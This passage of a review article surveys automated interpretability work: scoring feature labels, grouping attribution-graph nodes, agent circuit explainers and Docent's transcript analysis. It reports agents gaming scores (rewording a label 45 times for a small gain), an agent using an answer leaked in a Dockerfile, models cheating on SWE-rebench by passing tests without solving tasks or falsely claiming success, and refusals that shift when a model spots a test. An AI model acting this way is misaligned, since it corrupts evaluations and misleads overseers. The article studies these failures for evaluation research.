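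For the final comparison, researchers with interpretability experience labelled features in Neuronpedia, using its steering and its tests on new text. Claude Haiku 4.5, which had also written the automatic labels, scored all three sets of labels on 27 features.

| Measure | Human experts | Agent | Delphi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 58.0% | 80.9% | 85.1% |
| Fuzzing | 58.9% | 76.5% | 78.8% |
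| Embedding | 85.9% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Average | 67.6% | 81.6% | 83.8% |
| Features won | 1 | 13 | 13 |

(The summary at the top of their post compares 58% for the experts with 82% and 84% for the other two. This mixes the experts' detection score with the others' averages, and makes the overall gap look larger than it is.)

The agent's labels were usually shorter and easier to read than Delphi's, and sometimes they were clearly better. Delphi labeled one feature as responding to the preposition "on", while the agent correctly found that it responds to nouns about television. But the agent also spent a lot of effort on raising its score. On one feature, it tested four theories in five rounds, then reworded its label 45 times in pursuit of a 2% improvement without investigating any further. It rarely used steering, which the researchers had added to find features that act on the output. A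 label that describes the output doesn't help a scorer decide which passages activate the feature, so steering didn't help the agent raise its score.

### Are the features or the scorer to blame?

Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest that the quality of the features may limit how high all these scores can go. If a feature responds to several unrelated things, no short label can predict it well. They call their evidence for this weak and acknowledge that the scorer has trouble with detailed labels.

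Some evidence supports a ceiling. The best label for each feature averaged 91.6% on the five features whose activity was most concentrated on a single token, and 76.7% on the five with the most diffuse activity. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) reports a test without labels, in which a person has to find the one passage among five that doesn't belong with the feature. Across 56 features, people were right 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven, so some features are evidently hard to make sense of, whoever writes the label.

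However, a ceiling applies to every label for the same feature, so it can't explain why the experts scored so much lower than Delphi. The gap was slightly larger on the five most concentrated features, where the experts averaged 70.0% and Delphi 89.5%, than on the five most diffuse, where they averaged 59.5% and 76.2%. If poor features were the cause, the experts should have done about as well as Delphi on the concentrated ones, which are cleaner and easier to label.

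Scores for individual labels also suggest that the scorer makes mistakes. The worked example above uses a real feature with invented passage counts. Delphi's label for this feature, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection, while the experts' label, which also included "thus far" and "to date", scored 59%. Any passage that fits Delphi's label also fits the experts' label, so a scorer that applied both correctly would find at least as many active passages with the experts' label. It would lose many points on inactive passages only if an unusual number of them contained the extra phrases. It is much more likely that the scorer misapplied the experts' label.

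The experts described another feature as anticipating a next token related to applications. Their description scored 55% on detection, while Delphi's description of the input scored 85.5%. The scorer may have worked correctly here, because detection doesn't test what the model will write next. About 15% of the features that Parkhamchuk and Payne examined were of this kind, and all the automatic methods described them wrongly.

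A third label, about grammatical words used in nonstandard ways, scored 30.5%. A label that was merely unclear to the scorer should have scored close to 50%. The scorer must have misapplied this one fairly consistently, or else the label was wrong, although it had seemed accurate when people tested it by hand.

The embedding scores fit this account. That test compares numerical representations of the label and the passages, without asking a model to apply the label as a rule. The experts scored less than two points lower on it. The gap may also be small because the test is too coarse to separate good labels from bad ones.

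So feature quality probably explains much of the fall from concentrated to diffuse features, and the scorer probably explains most of the experts' deficit. Two further experiments could test the scorer's effect. A larger model could score the same 27 sets of labels, since *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) notes that smaller scorers give lower results on detection and fuzzing. People could also do the scoring, using a test like the one in *SAEExplainer* (2026), where three people read a label and chose which of two similar texts activated the feature. With the best labels, they were right on about 44 of 50 features, where guessing would give 25.

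High scores need checking as well. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing results stored on Neuronpedia for features of GPT-2. The software had highlighted an average of 3.6 tokens in inactive passages and 1.9 in active ones. A rule that only counted the highlights, and was given the number an inactive passage gets, scored 96.9%, while the language models that had read the labels scored 83.8%. A counting rule that wasn't given that number still beat the models on 500 new features, by 90.2% to 84.4%. One of the scorers did no worse when Chen removed the clue in the highlight counts, so it was apparently not relying on it, and Chen does not find that published rankings of features are wrong. Even so, a fuzzing score of 84% is hard to interpret when a rule that ignores the label can do better. Detection doesn't use highlights, so it doesn't have this flaw.

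In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built an interface to help people find out whether a bad score comes from the feature or the label. Three explainers label each feature, three metrics score the results, and the person looks at where they agree. The person sorts a small number of features into five categories, such as a feature with no coherent pattern or a label that missed the context, and a classifier extends these judgements to the rest of a dictionary of 16,384 features. The interface also recommends which features to inspect next, whereas Neuronpedia leaves that choice to its users. However, none of the five categories covers a feature that is mainly about the output, and agreement among explainers does not reveal such a feature when they all describe the input.

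### Experts as the standard

If the automatic score is unreliable, one could compare an agent's explanations with those of experts. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* on circuits, which are sets of model components that perform a task together. Most of the components were attention heads, which move information between tokens. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 ran experiments on each component, and GPT-5 judged whether its explanation matched the one that human researchers had published. The agent did fairly well on six tasks. It averaged 14 tool calls per component but did no better overall than the same model given a fixed set of results and a single attempt.

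Some of the disagreements were probably not the agent's fault. Researchers had described one attention head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token, but the agent's experiments did not consistently show this. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary passages, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them. An agent that reported this accurately could lose points for contradicting the published label.

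Agreement can also mislead, because the agent may already know the answer. Claude could name the components of one well-known circuit and describe their functions without running any experiments. The researchers mixed random noise into the agent's experimental results to see how much it relied on memory. Its accuracy fell substantially once the results were more than 70% noise, so memory alone doesn't explain its performance. At lower noise levels, it may have been remembering the answer or finding the real pattern despite the noise.

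They propose a test on the subject model itself. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's predictions, and a good grouping should put such heads together. On all five tasks where they tried this, the experts' groups did better than the agent's groups did on average, and random groups did much worse. Expert work therefore remains a useful guide, even though some of its labels are wrong. The swap test checks which heads belong together, but not whether their descriptions are correct.

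The same caution applies to the SPAR experts' labels. They are better by criteria that Parkhamchuk and Payne wrote, and the experts wrote the labels to meet those criteria. A correct prediction about new sentences or about the effect of steering would be the strongest support for such a label.

### What the agent hands back

As Parkhamchuk and Payne revised the agent's instructions, its labels became more like Delphi's, because Delphi's labels scored well. A simple script that tried several strategies and kept the label with the highest score beat both Delphi and the agent. In several runs, the agent found a correct explanation, kept refining it, and finished with a worse one. A person who receives only the final label and its score can't see any of this. When that person chooses the score, they also largely decide which findings the agent will keep, probably without meaning to.

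*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a system that gives the person more to examine. Its agents work in a shared Python environment, test competing labels on seven metrics, and log every prompt and result. If two quite different labels do about equally well, the system reports both. For one feature, one label was code and equations and the other was medical research. *NeuronScope* (2026) takes a related approach and sorts a neuron's activations by meaning before labelling each group.

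Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that a refined label beat the original for 64% to 83% of features, depending on the model. These rates are less impressive than they sound because up to four refined labels were compared with each original. If all five were equally good, a refined label would win 80% of the time by chance. Some individual corrections are more convincing. For example, one feature's original label was about knowledge of technology and troubleshooting, and the refined label added that the text is in informal French. Steering is optional in this system and does not affect the ranking by default, so an agent again has little reason to use it.

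The agent in *From Input to Output* (2026) has to keep three hypotheses about each feature: what activates it, what it does to the output, and what function connects the two. It revises them separately, using steering for the second and third. This way, the feature that anticipates applications could have both Delphi's description of its input and the experts' description of its effect, with no need to choose between them using a detection test.

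## Grouping and naming the nodes of an attribution graph

Turning a pruned attribution graph into a few named supernodes takes an experienced person about two hours per prompt, according to an estimate from a Neuronpedia podcast cited in *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (Birardi, 2025). Researchers have tried automating the task with a language model, with a set of fixed rules and with a clustering algorithm.

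### The Dallas graph by hand

*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski et al., 2025) presents the open-source library that Neuronpedia's graph browser runs on. The library starts from the subject model's ten most probable next tokens, or fewer if fewer make up 95% of the probability. It then holds the model's attention patterns and normalisation factors at the values they had on the prompt. With those fixed, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes, and a single backward pass gives all the contributions to one node. Repeating this for every node produces a table of direct effects.

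A transcoder never reproduces the model's layers perfectly, so the graph also contains error nodes for the part of each layer's output that the features miss. If much of the influence comes from error nodes, the features explain only part of the answer, however carefully someone groups them. The graph also cannot show why the model attended to one word rather than another, because it treats the attention patterns as fixed.

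The user then decides how much influence to keep, for example 80% for nodes and 95% for edges, and the library prunes the rest. Clicking a node in the browser shows the nodes that affect it most, the nodes it affects most, the passages on which it is most active and the tokens it promotes. The user can edit the node's label and pin the node, which copies it to a smaller graph alongside. In the smaller graph, the user can group pinned nodes into supernodes and name them.

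Hanna and colleagues link to a finished graph of Gemma-2-2B on the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is". Its 26 pinned nodes are the input tokens "capital", "state" and "Dallas", the output token "Austin", and 22 features, 19 of which are grouped into five supernodes.

| Supernode | Features | Token where they are active |
|---|---|---|
| capital | 5 | capital |
| state | 2 | state |
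| Texas | 6 | Dallas |
| preposition followed by place name | 2 | is |
| capital cities / say a capital city | 4 | is |

The six Texas features are active at the token "Dallas", so the path runs from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin", as it did in Claude 3.5 Haiku. One less obvious choice in the graph concerns a Texas feature in layer 20 that is active at both "Dallas" and "is". It belongs to the Texas supernode at "Dallas" but is a separate node at "is", where the model produces its answer.

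Steering a supernode tests the explanation that the graph suggests. People have been able to do this on the graph page itself since August 2025, as Lin (2025) demonstrates in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*. Suppressing the "capital" supernode changed the model's answer to "Texas". Suppressing the "Texas" supernode changed it to "Albany", so the model had lost the state but still named a state capital. Lin also added a California feature from outside the graph, and the model answered "Sacramento".

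Hanna and colleagues made a similar swap in code, multiplying the Texas features by −4 and the California features by 10. On a slightly reworded prompt, "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30%. Experimenters choose the multipliers in such tests, and these push the features far from their normal values. The swap shows that the features can control the answer, but it is weaker evidence of how much they contribute in ordinary use.

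The page stores the pinned nodes, the groups and their names in its web address. A colleague who opens the link gets the same graph, and a script can read the groups from the link and steer them. The graph is a convenient place to hand off work because people and software can record their groups in the same form.

### Letting a model read the labels

The simplest way to automate the grouping is to give a language model the labels and ask it to sort them. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, did this with GPT-5 mini on graphs from Gemma-2-2B. GPT-5 mini first describes each feature, using five passages on which it is active and the tokens it promotes or suppresses. Then it sorts the descriptions in three phases:

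1. It reads the 50 most influential features, together with the prompt and the subject model's three most likely next tokens, and proposes named groups.
2. It assigns the remaining features in batches of 50, and rarely adds a new group.
3. It reviews the result, merging equivalent groups, dropping irrelevant ones and moving misplaced features.

The instructions keep features that represent Texas apart from features that lead the model to say "Texas". A graph of 40 to 80 features costs about five cents, and one of about 585 features costs about 60 cents.

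Patel and colleagues tried this on 100 prompts like the Dallas one, half about US states and half about countries. GPT-5 mini produced a supernode for the intermediate state or country in 97 of them. In two of the others it overlooked the relevant features, and in the last the pruned graph had none. Switching the supernodes off lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling them raised it. These steering results make it unlikely that GPT-5 mini was usually labeling groups of unrelated features from its own knowledge, such as writing "Texas" because it knows that Dallas is in Texas.

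The task suited the instructions, though. GPT-5 mini had instructions to preserve intermediate reasoning steps and to lean towards keeping neighbouring states and nearby countries, which is useful for capitals but for little else. The method also needs features with clear labels. When Patel and colleagues ran it on the same model's raw neurons, it placed only 22% of them in groups, compared with 60% of the transcoder features, and the Vermont supernode disappeared on a prompt about Burlington.

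GPT-5 mini's groups were also compared with those that people had made for 15 graphs. A model wrote a new description of every group, so the comparison measures only how well the features in a group fit together, not the names people had chosen. In one test, a judge had to find the one feature description out of ten that belonged to the group. It succeeded 67% of the time for the human groups and 83% for GPT-5 mini's when GPT-5 mini had sorted the 100 most influential features. In the other test, the judge had to pick the five of ten passages that activated features in the group, and it scored 82% for both the human groups and GPT-5 mini's.

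The second result is probably fairer. GPT-5 mini grouped features by their descriptions, so a test that uses the same kind of description favours it. People also look at where a feature sits in the graph and what it connects to, which GPT-5 mini is not given. A group based on position and connections can make sense even if its features' descriptions differ.

Groups can be coherent and score well without explaining how the model computes its answer, as happened with addition. Earlier research had found that models add with two parallel processes, one that works out the last digit exactly and another that estimates the size of the sum. Patel and colleagues ran their method on about 200 addition prompts and got 1,885 supernodes, but only 12 had names that described any arithmetic mechanism. Most of the other names referred to digits or symbols in the prompt, or to the model being about to produce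 a number. Yet on a sample of 20 of these graphs, the judge matched features to groups 87% of the time.

### Rules and probe prompts

Birardi's method doesn't rely on existing labels. It tests how each feature responds to new prompts, in four steps:

1. A language model suggests concepts that might play a part in the answer, such as "Texas" or "capital", and a person accepts or edits the list.
2. The language model writes 5 to 10 probe prompts that keep the sentence structure and change the content, for instance by replacing Texas with California.
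3. The software records which token activates each feature most strongly in each probe, and how concentrated the activity is.
4. Fixed rules sort the features into types and name them.

A feature that peaks on the same word in at least 80% of the probes is a detector for that word. A feature is a "say X" feature if at least half of its peaks fall on words such as "is" or "the", it does this consistently, and it is in layer 7 or later. Its name comes from the nearest content word, so a feature that peaks on "is" just before "Austin" becomes "Say (Austin)". For features that respond to a whole phrase, the rule uses

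$$\text{sparsity} = \frac{\text{peak} - \text{mean}}{\text{peak}}$$

where the peak and mean are the feature's highest and average activation on a probe. With invented numbers, a feature that peaks at 10 and averages 2 scores 0.8, so it responds to something specific. One that peaks at 10 and averages 7 scores 0.3, which is under the limit of 0.45, and the rules classify it as a relationship feature.

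Because the rules are explicit, a person who disagrees with a group can find the threshold responsible and change it. With GPT-5 mini, they would have to reword the instructions and hope that nothing else changed. The probes can also improve on a stored label. The rules renamed one feature in the Dallas graph from its automatic label, "AssemblyCulture", to "(texas) related", which fits the passage that activates it most, a Texas government document.

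Birardi estimates that the first analysis of a prompt now takes 10 to 20 minutes. His scripts query Neuronpedia through its API and produce a file that a person can load back into the graph browser. An agent could run the same steps, and the person would approve the concepts at the start and inspect the groups at the end.

The approval matters because names can come only from words in the probes. If nobody thinks of a concept, its features get another concept's name or no name. The rules are also fragile, and Birardi tuned their thresholds by hand. When he used English probes on a French prompt about the opposite of "petit", the method found no valid groups. French probes helped, but he still considers the method unreliable across languages.

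In his comparison with other groupings, features in the rule-based groups peaked on the same token more than twice as consistently as features in groups based on similar activations. But the rules use peak tokens to form the groups, so they were bound to do well on that measure. The first version also included no steering. Birardi and Paulo add 45,596 interventions that swap one entity for another in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, and report that the labelled supernodes behaved as predicted in all four factual domains they tried. This is much better evidence for the names, at least on short factual prompts.

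### ADAG's attribution profiles

In *ADAG* (April 2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues at Stanford and Transluce group neurons by what they do on the prompts under study. They argue that the usual evidence about a feature is too local, because it shows only the token where the feature is active and the tokens it promotes there. A neuron may depend on much earlier words and affect much later ones. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the eight preceding tokens account well for a neuron's activity only in the first three layers.

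ADAG therefore gives each neuron an attribution profile made up of two lists. One contains the contribution of each input token to the neuron's activation. The other contains the neuron's contribution to each of the likeliest next tokens. Both use the same activation-times-gradient calculation as Monitor. To compare two neurons on one prompt, ADAG measures the similarity $a$ of their input lists and the similarity $c$ of their output lists, sets any negative value to zero, and combines them:

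$$S = \frac{2ac}{a + c}$$

Suppose two neurons both depend mainly on the token "Dallas", so $a$ is 0.9, but one promotes "Austin" and the other suppresses it, so $c$ is 0. This formula gives 0, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.45 and might put the neurons in the same group, where their effects would partly cancel when somebody steered the group. ADAG then averages $S$ over all the prompts on which both neurons appear.

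The next step is spectral clustering. It treats the neurons as a network in which similar neurons have strong links, gives each neuron coordinates that place strongly linked ones close together, and divides these points into groups. The user must choose the number of groups. Arora and colleagues chose 64 for the questions about capitals and 256 for addition.

Finally, ADAG labels the groups with an explainer and a simulator, much as Choi and colleagues did for single neurons. Each group gets one description of its average input list and another of its average output list, and Claude Opus 4.6 condenses the two into a short name.

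To check the labels separately from the clustering, the team used eight supernodes that people had already picked out for the Dallas prompt. An expert and the explainer described each supernode from the same examples. On inputs, their average scores were about equal, at 0.779 for the expert and 0.774 for the explainer. On outputs, the explainer scored much higher, at 0.812 compared with 0.648 for the expert.

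The explainer had several advantages over the expert. It got 20 attempts at each label, and the best was chosen using the same score as in the comparison. The team noticed substantial gains on input labels just from raising the number of attempts from 5 to 20. For outputs, Claude Haiku 4.5 both wrote the descriptions and made the predictions, and it may predict better from its own wording than from a person's. The averages also don't show that the expert's input labels scored higher for all three "say" groups, which are the groups closest to the model's answer (0.665 against 0.437 for "say Austin"). This may not hold elsewhere, because the comparison covered only eight groups from one well-understood task.

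### Switching off ADAG's groups

The ablations test the whole process, including the clustering. Llama normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. When Arora and colleagues switched off the group named "capital city first token", the answer became "Texas", at 93.4%. This matches Lin's result for the "capital" supernode in a different model. Without the group "Dallas Texas", "Austin" fell to 52.7% and "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%. Without a group that suppresses southern capitals, "Austin" rose slightly, to 98.4%. Switching off most of the other groups made little difference.

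These effects fit the names, but the name "Dallas Texas" is a problem. In the human version of this graph, Dallas and Texas are separate supernodes, and the example became well known because of the step from one to the other. ADAG puts both in a single group, probably because of how it compares neurons. The neurons that represent Dallas and those that represent Texas both depend on the token "Dallas" and promote "Austin", so their profiles look alike. A larger number of groups might separate them, but the user would have to suspect a missing step to ask for more groups.

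The names are also less stable than they appear in a finished graph. In the paper's tables, one group is called both "western state capitals" and "Montana capitals", another both "Oklahoma Tulsa" and "Ohio Oklahoma", and a third both "not[factual city answers]" and "not[Phoenix Arizona]". A reader who saw only one name from a pair could form quite a different idea of what the group does than a reader who saw only the other. The longer descriptions behind the names can be worse, such as one that begins with the non-word "mustacheardownloader".

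On addition, ADAG finds groups that look much more like a mechanism than GPT-5 mini's did, such as "correct even sums" and "sums near 42". But steering does not fully support the names. For 18 + 24, switching off "sums near 42" left the answer 42 at 93.8%, about the same as switching off groups for unrelated sums, while switching off "first operand echo" lowered it to 75.4%. Switching off or doubling any single group did not change the top answer. The model may have enough parallel routes to the answer that it can do without any one of them, in which case testing groups one at a time can't show which names are right.

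Arora and colleagues also used ADAG to find groups of neurons that make Llama more or less likely to give harmful medical advice.

### Reviewing graphs that a model has picked out

Grouping features with an LLM costs a few cents per graph, so researchers don't have to decide in advance which prompts deserve two hours of work. The workshop abstract of *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* describes a trial on 200 graphs from Wikipedia sentences, which the full paper expands to 1,000. GPT-5 mini grouped the features in every graph for perhaps $50 in total. GPT-5.4 then rated each graph from 1 to 10 on criteria such as hidden intermediate concepts, competing answers and unexpected mechanisms. Patel and colleagues used the ratings to choose ten graphs to read themselves, and found two of interest.

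In one graph, Gemma continued "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". The sentence mentions no water, but the graph had supernodes about rivers, and when the researchers let the model keep writing, it produced "Fork of the Flathead River". They take this as a sign that the model was planning ahead. In the other graph, the model was about to complete the name of an Academy Award, and separate supernodes for animation, documentaries and other categories were active at once. The researchers do not report steering the supernodes in either graph, so both interpretations are still hypotheses. The river features, for example, might be active only because "North Fork" is usually the name of a river.

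Finding two promising graphs by reading ten is a good use of a person's time. The team reports no check of the other 990, so we don't know what the procedure missed. Reading a random 20 of them would give some idea. The judge also works mainly from the supernode names, with a sample of feature descriptions, so it can recognise an unusual mechanism only if the names indicate one. If the Wikipedia sentences had included sums, the judge would probably have missed the addition mechanism, because almost none of the groups on the graphs of sums were named after it.

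Changing the order of work also changes the person's job. Someone who draws a graph by hand reads the evidence for each feature before naming the group, and has usually seen many features they left out. A reviewer reads the names first and can still open a group to check the evidence, but has little reason to if the name is plausible.

### What disappears inside a group

Some of what a reviewer misses is no longer in the graph. Neuronpedia's Replacement score measures the share of the influence between prompt and answer that passes through the displayed features. Across Birardi's five prompts, it averaged 0.70 for the full graphs and 0.54 for the simplified ones, so nearly half of the influence in the simplified graphs ran through error nodes or features that the reader couldn't see. The score is useful as a warning about missing features but not for judging the groups, since it hardly changed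 when Birardi grouped the same features in three quite different ways.

The choice of what to leave out can also be wrong for the question being studied. GPT-5 mini's instructions call grammar mostly pointless unless the prompt is about it, but elsewhere forbid groups for grammatical patterns under any circumstances. Several of the 15 human-annotated graphs are about grammar. One is for Gemma's continuation of "The keys on the cabinet" with "are", and Hanna and colleagues show a feature in it that responds to the ends of plural subjects. Someone studying that prompt needs such grammatical features, which the stricter rule discards.

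Other details are lost when features share a name. In the Dallas graph, one feature responds to "capital" in the financial sense. A person might leave it out, or might wonder why it is active in a question about geography. GPT-5 mini's instructions are to group such features under a name like "capital (general)", which doesn't mention finance. Grouping also hides each feature's position in the graph. The six features in the hand-drawn Texas supernode run from layer 4 to layer 20, and a single node can't show whether the early ones activate the late ones or all of them respond to "Dallas" independently.

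Steering a supernode tests only the group as a whole, as does switching off 500 neurons in Monitor. To find out which of the six Texas features matter, a reviewer has to steer each one separately, which takes six tests instead of one. Separate tests are most worthwhile for large groups. When GPT-5 mini sorted complete graphs, its supernodes averaged 26 features, compared with five in the human versions.

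### Can an agent test its own explanations?

If people no longer have time to test every group, an agent could run the tests too. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, but for attention heads and whole layers of neurons, which are larger units than supernodes. They used 84 small transformers that other researchers had trained to carry out known programs, so each component's correct role was on record and an agent couldn't have read it in a published paper. Their agent, HyVE, observes a component, proposes a role for it, and writes code to test the proposal by changing the component's activity. If the test refutes the proposal, HyVE tries again, up to three times.

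With the best models, HyVE chose the right type of role for 79% of components and described the overall task correctly for 83% of the transformers. In a sample the researchers checked by hand, almost every hypothesis from the three strongest models followed from the agent's observations. Testing hypotheses was harder than forming them. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but only 52% of its code ran without an error. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote code that ran 93% of the time, but its tests often covered only part of the hypothesis.

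The researchers also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, using the same Claude model without HyVE's fixed sequence of steps. It tested its explanation by changing a component's activity in only 15 cases. In 12 others it relied on observation alone, and in four it worked out the task from the example inputs and outputs without loading the model under study. Its descriptions of the tasks were still correct as often as HyVE's, at 77%. Someone who read only those descriptions could not tell which ones the agent had tested.

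A good guess from examples was often right for these small transformers, but such guesses are less reliable for a naturally trained model. Khan and colleagues ran HyVE on ten components of Llama-3-8B that take part in adding three numbers. Some of these components look important but have little effect when someone intervenes on them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described eight correctly and two partly correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the highest task accuracy on the small transformers, got one right and seven wrong. It often treated a component as a cause of the answer because the component's activity correlated with the answer.

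One circuit is a poor basis for ranking the models, but this result shows that a good record on small artificial transformers may not carry over. When HyVE runs out of attempts, it keeps its last hypothesis as a tentative explanation. If an agent returns only a name for each node, a tentative role looks much like a confirmed one. Khan and colleagues recommend keeping incomplete and failed experiments visible to the person reviewing the work. In a graph browser, each supernode could include a record of the agent's steering tests, their strengths, and the subject model's outputs.

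## Analysing large sets of agent transcripts with Docent

Transcripts are already text, so people can read them without anyone labelling them first, but there is a lot to read. Meng and colleagues point out that a benchmark of 100 tasks, with ten runs of each, produces millions of tokens, and that somebody might read for hours to find a few broken tasks. Docent has language models do most of this reading. In the first version, from March 2025, a person searched and sorted transcripts directly in a visual tool. Since June 2026, a coding agent has instead written an analysis plan for the person to inspect.

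### Searching, grouping and re-running in 2025

The first version of Docent summarised each run and marked the moments where the agent made a mistake or did something unexpected. Clicking on part of a summary opened the relevant place in the transcript. Users could also search by asking a question in ordinary language, such as whether the agent had done anything irrelevant to its task, and a language model looked for matches in every transcript. To group the matches, a model first wrote a short description of how each transcript matched the question. A large model then proposed groups, and a smaller one sorted the descriptions into them.

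Docent also saved the state of the agent's virtual machine during a run, so a user could go back to an earlier step, edit a message or a tool result, and let the agent continue from there. Editing a transcript this way is roughly analogous to steering a model's features.

Meng and colleagues used Docent on AgentHarm, a benchmark that tests whether agents will help with harmful tasks. In one run, Claude tried to open a file that didn't exist, and the error message contained the folder name "benchmark/harmful_tools/". Claude then refused the user's request to plagiarise a short story. When the team changed the folder name to "tools/" and resumed the run, Claude no longer refused. The original folder name probably revealed that this was a test, but models don't refuse consistently, so a different result in one run could be due to chance.

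The team ran a similar test on Cybench, a set of professional-level cybersecurity tasks. They searched for unintended shortcuts and found a run in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had found the answer in a Dockerfile, the file of instructions for building the test environment, which had accidentally been left where the agent could read it. When they deleted the answer from the tool's output and had Claude try again ten times, it failed every time. This is fairly convincing evidence that the original success depended on the leak.

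### Missing tools in InterCode

The best-known result from the first version concerns InterCode, an easier benchmark in which an agent has to find a piece of text hidden in a file system. GPT-4o attempted 79 of its tasks five times each and succeeded in 68.6% of the runs.

The team asked Docent to group the reasons GPT-4o got stuck. Many involved tools that weren't installed, so the team then asked which tools the agent had tried to use but couldn't. They installed 14 software packages, turned on network access, and ran the benchmark again. GPT-4o now succeeded in 78% of runs, or about 308 out of 395 instead of 271. The gain is unlikely to be due to chance.

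In its announcement, Transluce attributed the increase to "simply adding those packages". Network access probably helped too. At least one task required the agent to download a file, which it could do reliably once it had a connection. Some of the new packages, such as one that looks up the owners of internet addresses, are also of little use offline. Nobody ran the benchmark with only one of the two changes, so their separate effects are unknown.

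After the repair, GPT-4o still failed 11 tasks on every attempt. The team went through these by hand and found that four were broken:

- The answer key for one was wrong because of a missing backslash.
- Two required the agent to look at a picture, which its scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) did not allow.
- One asked who owned a particular internet address, and the owner had changed since somebody wrote the task.

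Excluding those four tasks raises the solve rate to about 82%. GPT-4o could solve five of the other seven with hints, such as a reminder to look at a file named "hidden" that it had already found. These successes show how close the agent had come, but not that it would have solved the tasks alone. For one task, the team had to search the web to work out what hint to give.

Docent was good at finding the missing tools because the transcripts showed GPT-4o calling a program and getting an error. They contained no such evidence of the change of ownership, so a model reading them would see a reasonable answer marked wrong and could only guess why. Transluce now advises people to ask questions whose answers are evident from the transcripts, because models are more likely to make something up when the answer depends on other data or on how the test system works.

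The error in measuring GPT-4o's score on this benchmark still matters, even though the score is of little interest today. Tests like InterCode help people estimate how dangerous a model could be in a cyberattack, and a missing package makes a model look safer than it is.

### From a visual tool to a program

Docent's *Precisely understand complex AI behaviors* page describes an intermediate version, in which users settled on a rubric before the search began and Docent drew charts of the results. The 2026 version also uses a written procedure but applies it to the whole analysis.

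To use Docent with Claude Code or another coding agent, a person first adds a plugin. According to Transluce, the plugin contains two skills, which are sets of instructions for particular jobs. One uploads existing logs to Docent, and the other writes analyses. The person then types a question and says which collection of runs it is about, and the agent writes a short Python script in response. When the script runs, it registers the steps of the analysis plan and how they depend on one another before sending anything to a language model.

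A query step selects, filters, groups or counts runs, using a restricted, read-only form of SQL. It doesn't use a language model, so the same query on the same data always gives the same table. A reading step then calls a language model once for each row of that table, with the row's contents inserted into the prompt. The query therefore determines what the model reads and how many calls there are to pay for. A plan can also contain notes, which explain the steps but have no effect.

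The agent also decides how much of each run the judge will read. By default, the judge gets every message but none of the metadata, such as the run's score or settings. In the plan, the agent can add metadata fields, or cut the transcript to the last five messages or to a few messages on either side of the first error.

Leaving out the score can help because a judge given a failing score may find fault with harmless steps. But the judge may also lack information it needs. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that identifying reward hacking, in which an agent gets a good score without doing the task as intended, requires the full instructions and constraints as well as the agent's actions. If a collection stores some of those constraints as metadata, someone has to notice them and give them to the judge.

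Finally, the plan specifies the format of the answer. The agent might ask for "match" or "no match" with an explanation, and it can require the explanation to cite passages from the run.

### A plan for 100 transcripts

Transluce's documentation gives a complete example, which looks for common mistakes in a collection:

1. A query picks 100 transcripts.
2. A reading step sends each one to GPT-5.4 mini, a small model, and asks for one or two sentences on any mistakes the agent made. This takes 100 calls.
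3. A second query collects the 100 summaries into a single row.
4. Because there is only one row, the next reading step makes only one call. GPT-5.5, a larger model, reads all the summaries together and sorts them into five to ten categories.

If the person wants to change something after seeing the categories, Transluce recommends editing or extending the script and rerunning all of it, because Docent reuses the stored results of every step whose inputs and settings haven't changed. How much Docent has to recompute depends on where in the chain the change is made.

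| Change to the script | New model calls |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Different wording for the categories step | 1 |
| Different wording or model for the summaries | 101 |
| An added step that reads all 100 transcripts again | 100 |

The added step in the last row is often worthwhile. Step 4 describes the categories in prose, and any numbers it includes are a model's rough estimates from 100 short summaries. To get a proper count, the script can run a new reading of the original transcripts with the category names from step 4 as the only permitted answers. A query then counts the answers. The list should include "none of these" so that transcripts that fit no category aren't forced into one.

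The example has two weaknesses that a careful reader could spot before paying to run it. First, asking about "any mistakes" invites the small model to find one in every run, including runs that went perfectly. Second, the large model never reads a transcript, so if the small model overlooks a serious error in a long run, that error can't affect the categories, however capable the large model is.

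A person can check for this partway through, because Docent lets them approve one reading step at a time. They can run the summaries and compare ten of them with their transcripts before approving the categories step.

### Looking for cheating in SWE-rebench

Transluce demonstrated analysis plans on SWE-rebench, a benchmark that measures how many recent changes to real software projects an agent can produce. Models are known to cheat on such benchmarks by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem, falsely claiming success, or copying a solution left in the test environment. The team asked Claude Code to score runs for possible cheating.

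Claude's script had one query, which selected 200 runs that the benchmark had marked as solved, and one reading step, which sent each run to GPT-5.5 with a rubric defining suspicious behaviour. Before approving the 200 calls, the team could read the whole prompt on the page and open a panel to see which metadata GPT-5.5 would receive. They report finding instances of cheating in about 15 minutes.

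Selecting only solved runs suits the question of how much of a score is genuine, since failed runs add nothing to the score. The query sorts the solved runs by their identification codes and takes the first 200. Docent generates these codes at random, so the first 200 are in effect a random sample. They are also the same 200 every time, which lets Docent reuse the stored results. A person reviewing the plan can't tell from the query that the codes are random, but has to know it to judge the query correctly. If the codes followed upload order, the 200 runs might all come from one model or one kind of task.

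A sample of 200 solved runs is enough to find common forms of cheating, but it can miss rare ones. If 1% of solved runs involve cheating, there is a 13% chance that the sample contains none. If the rate is 0.5%, the chance is 37%.

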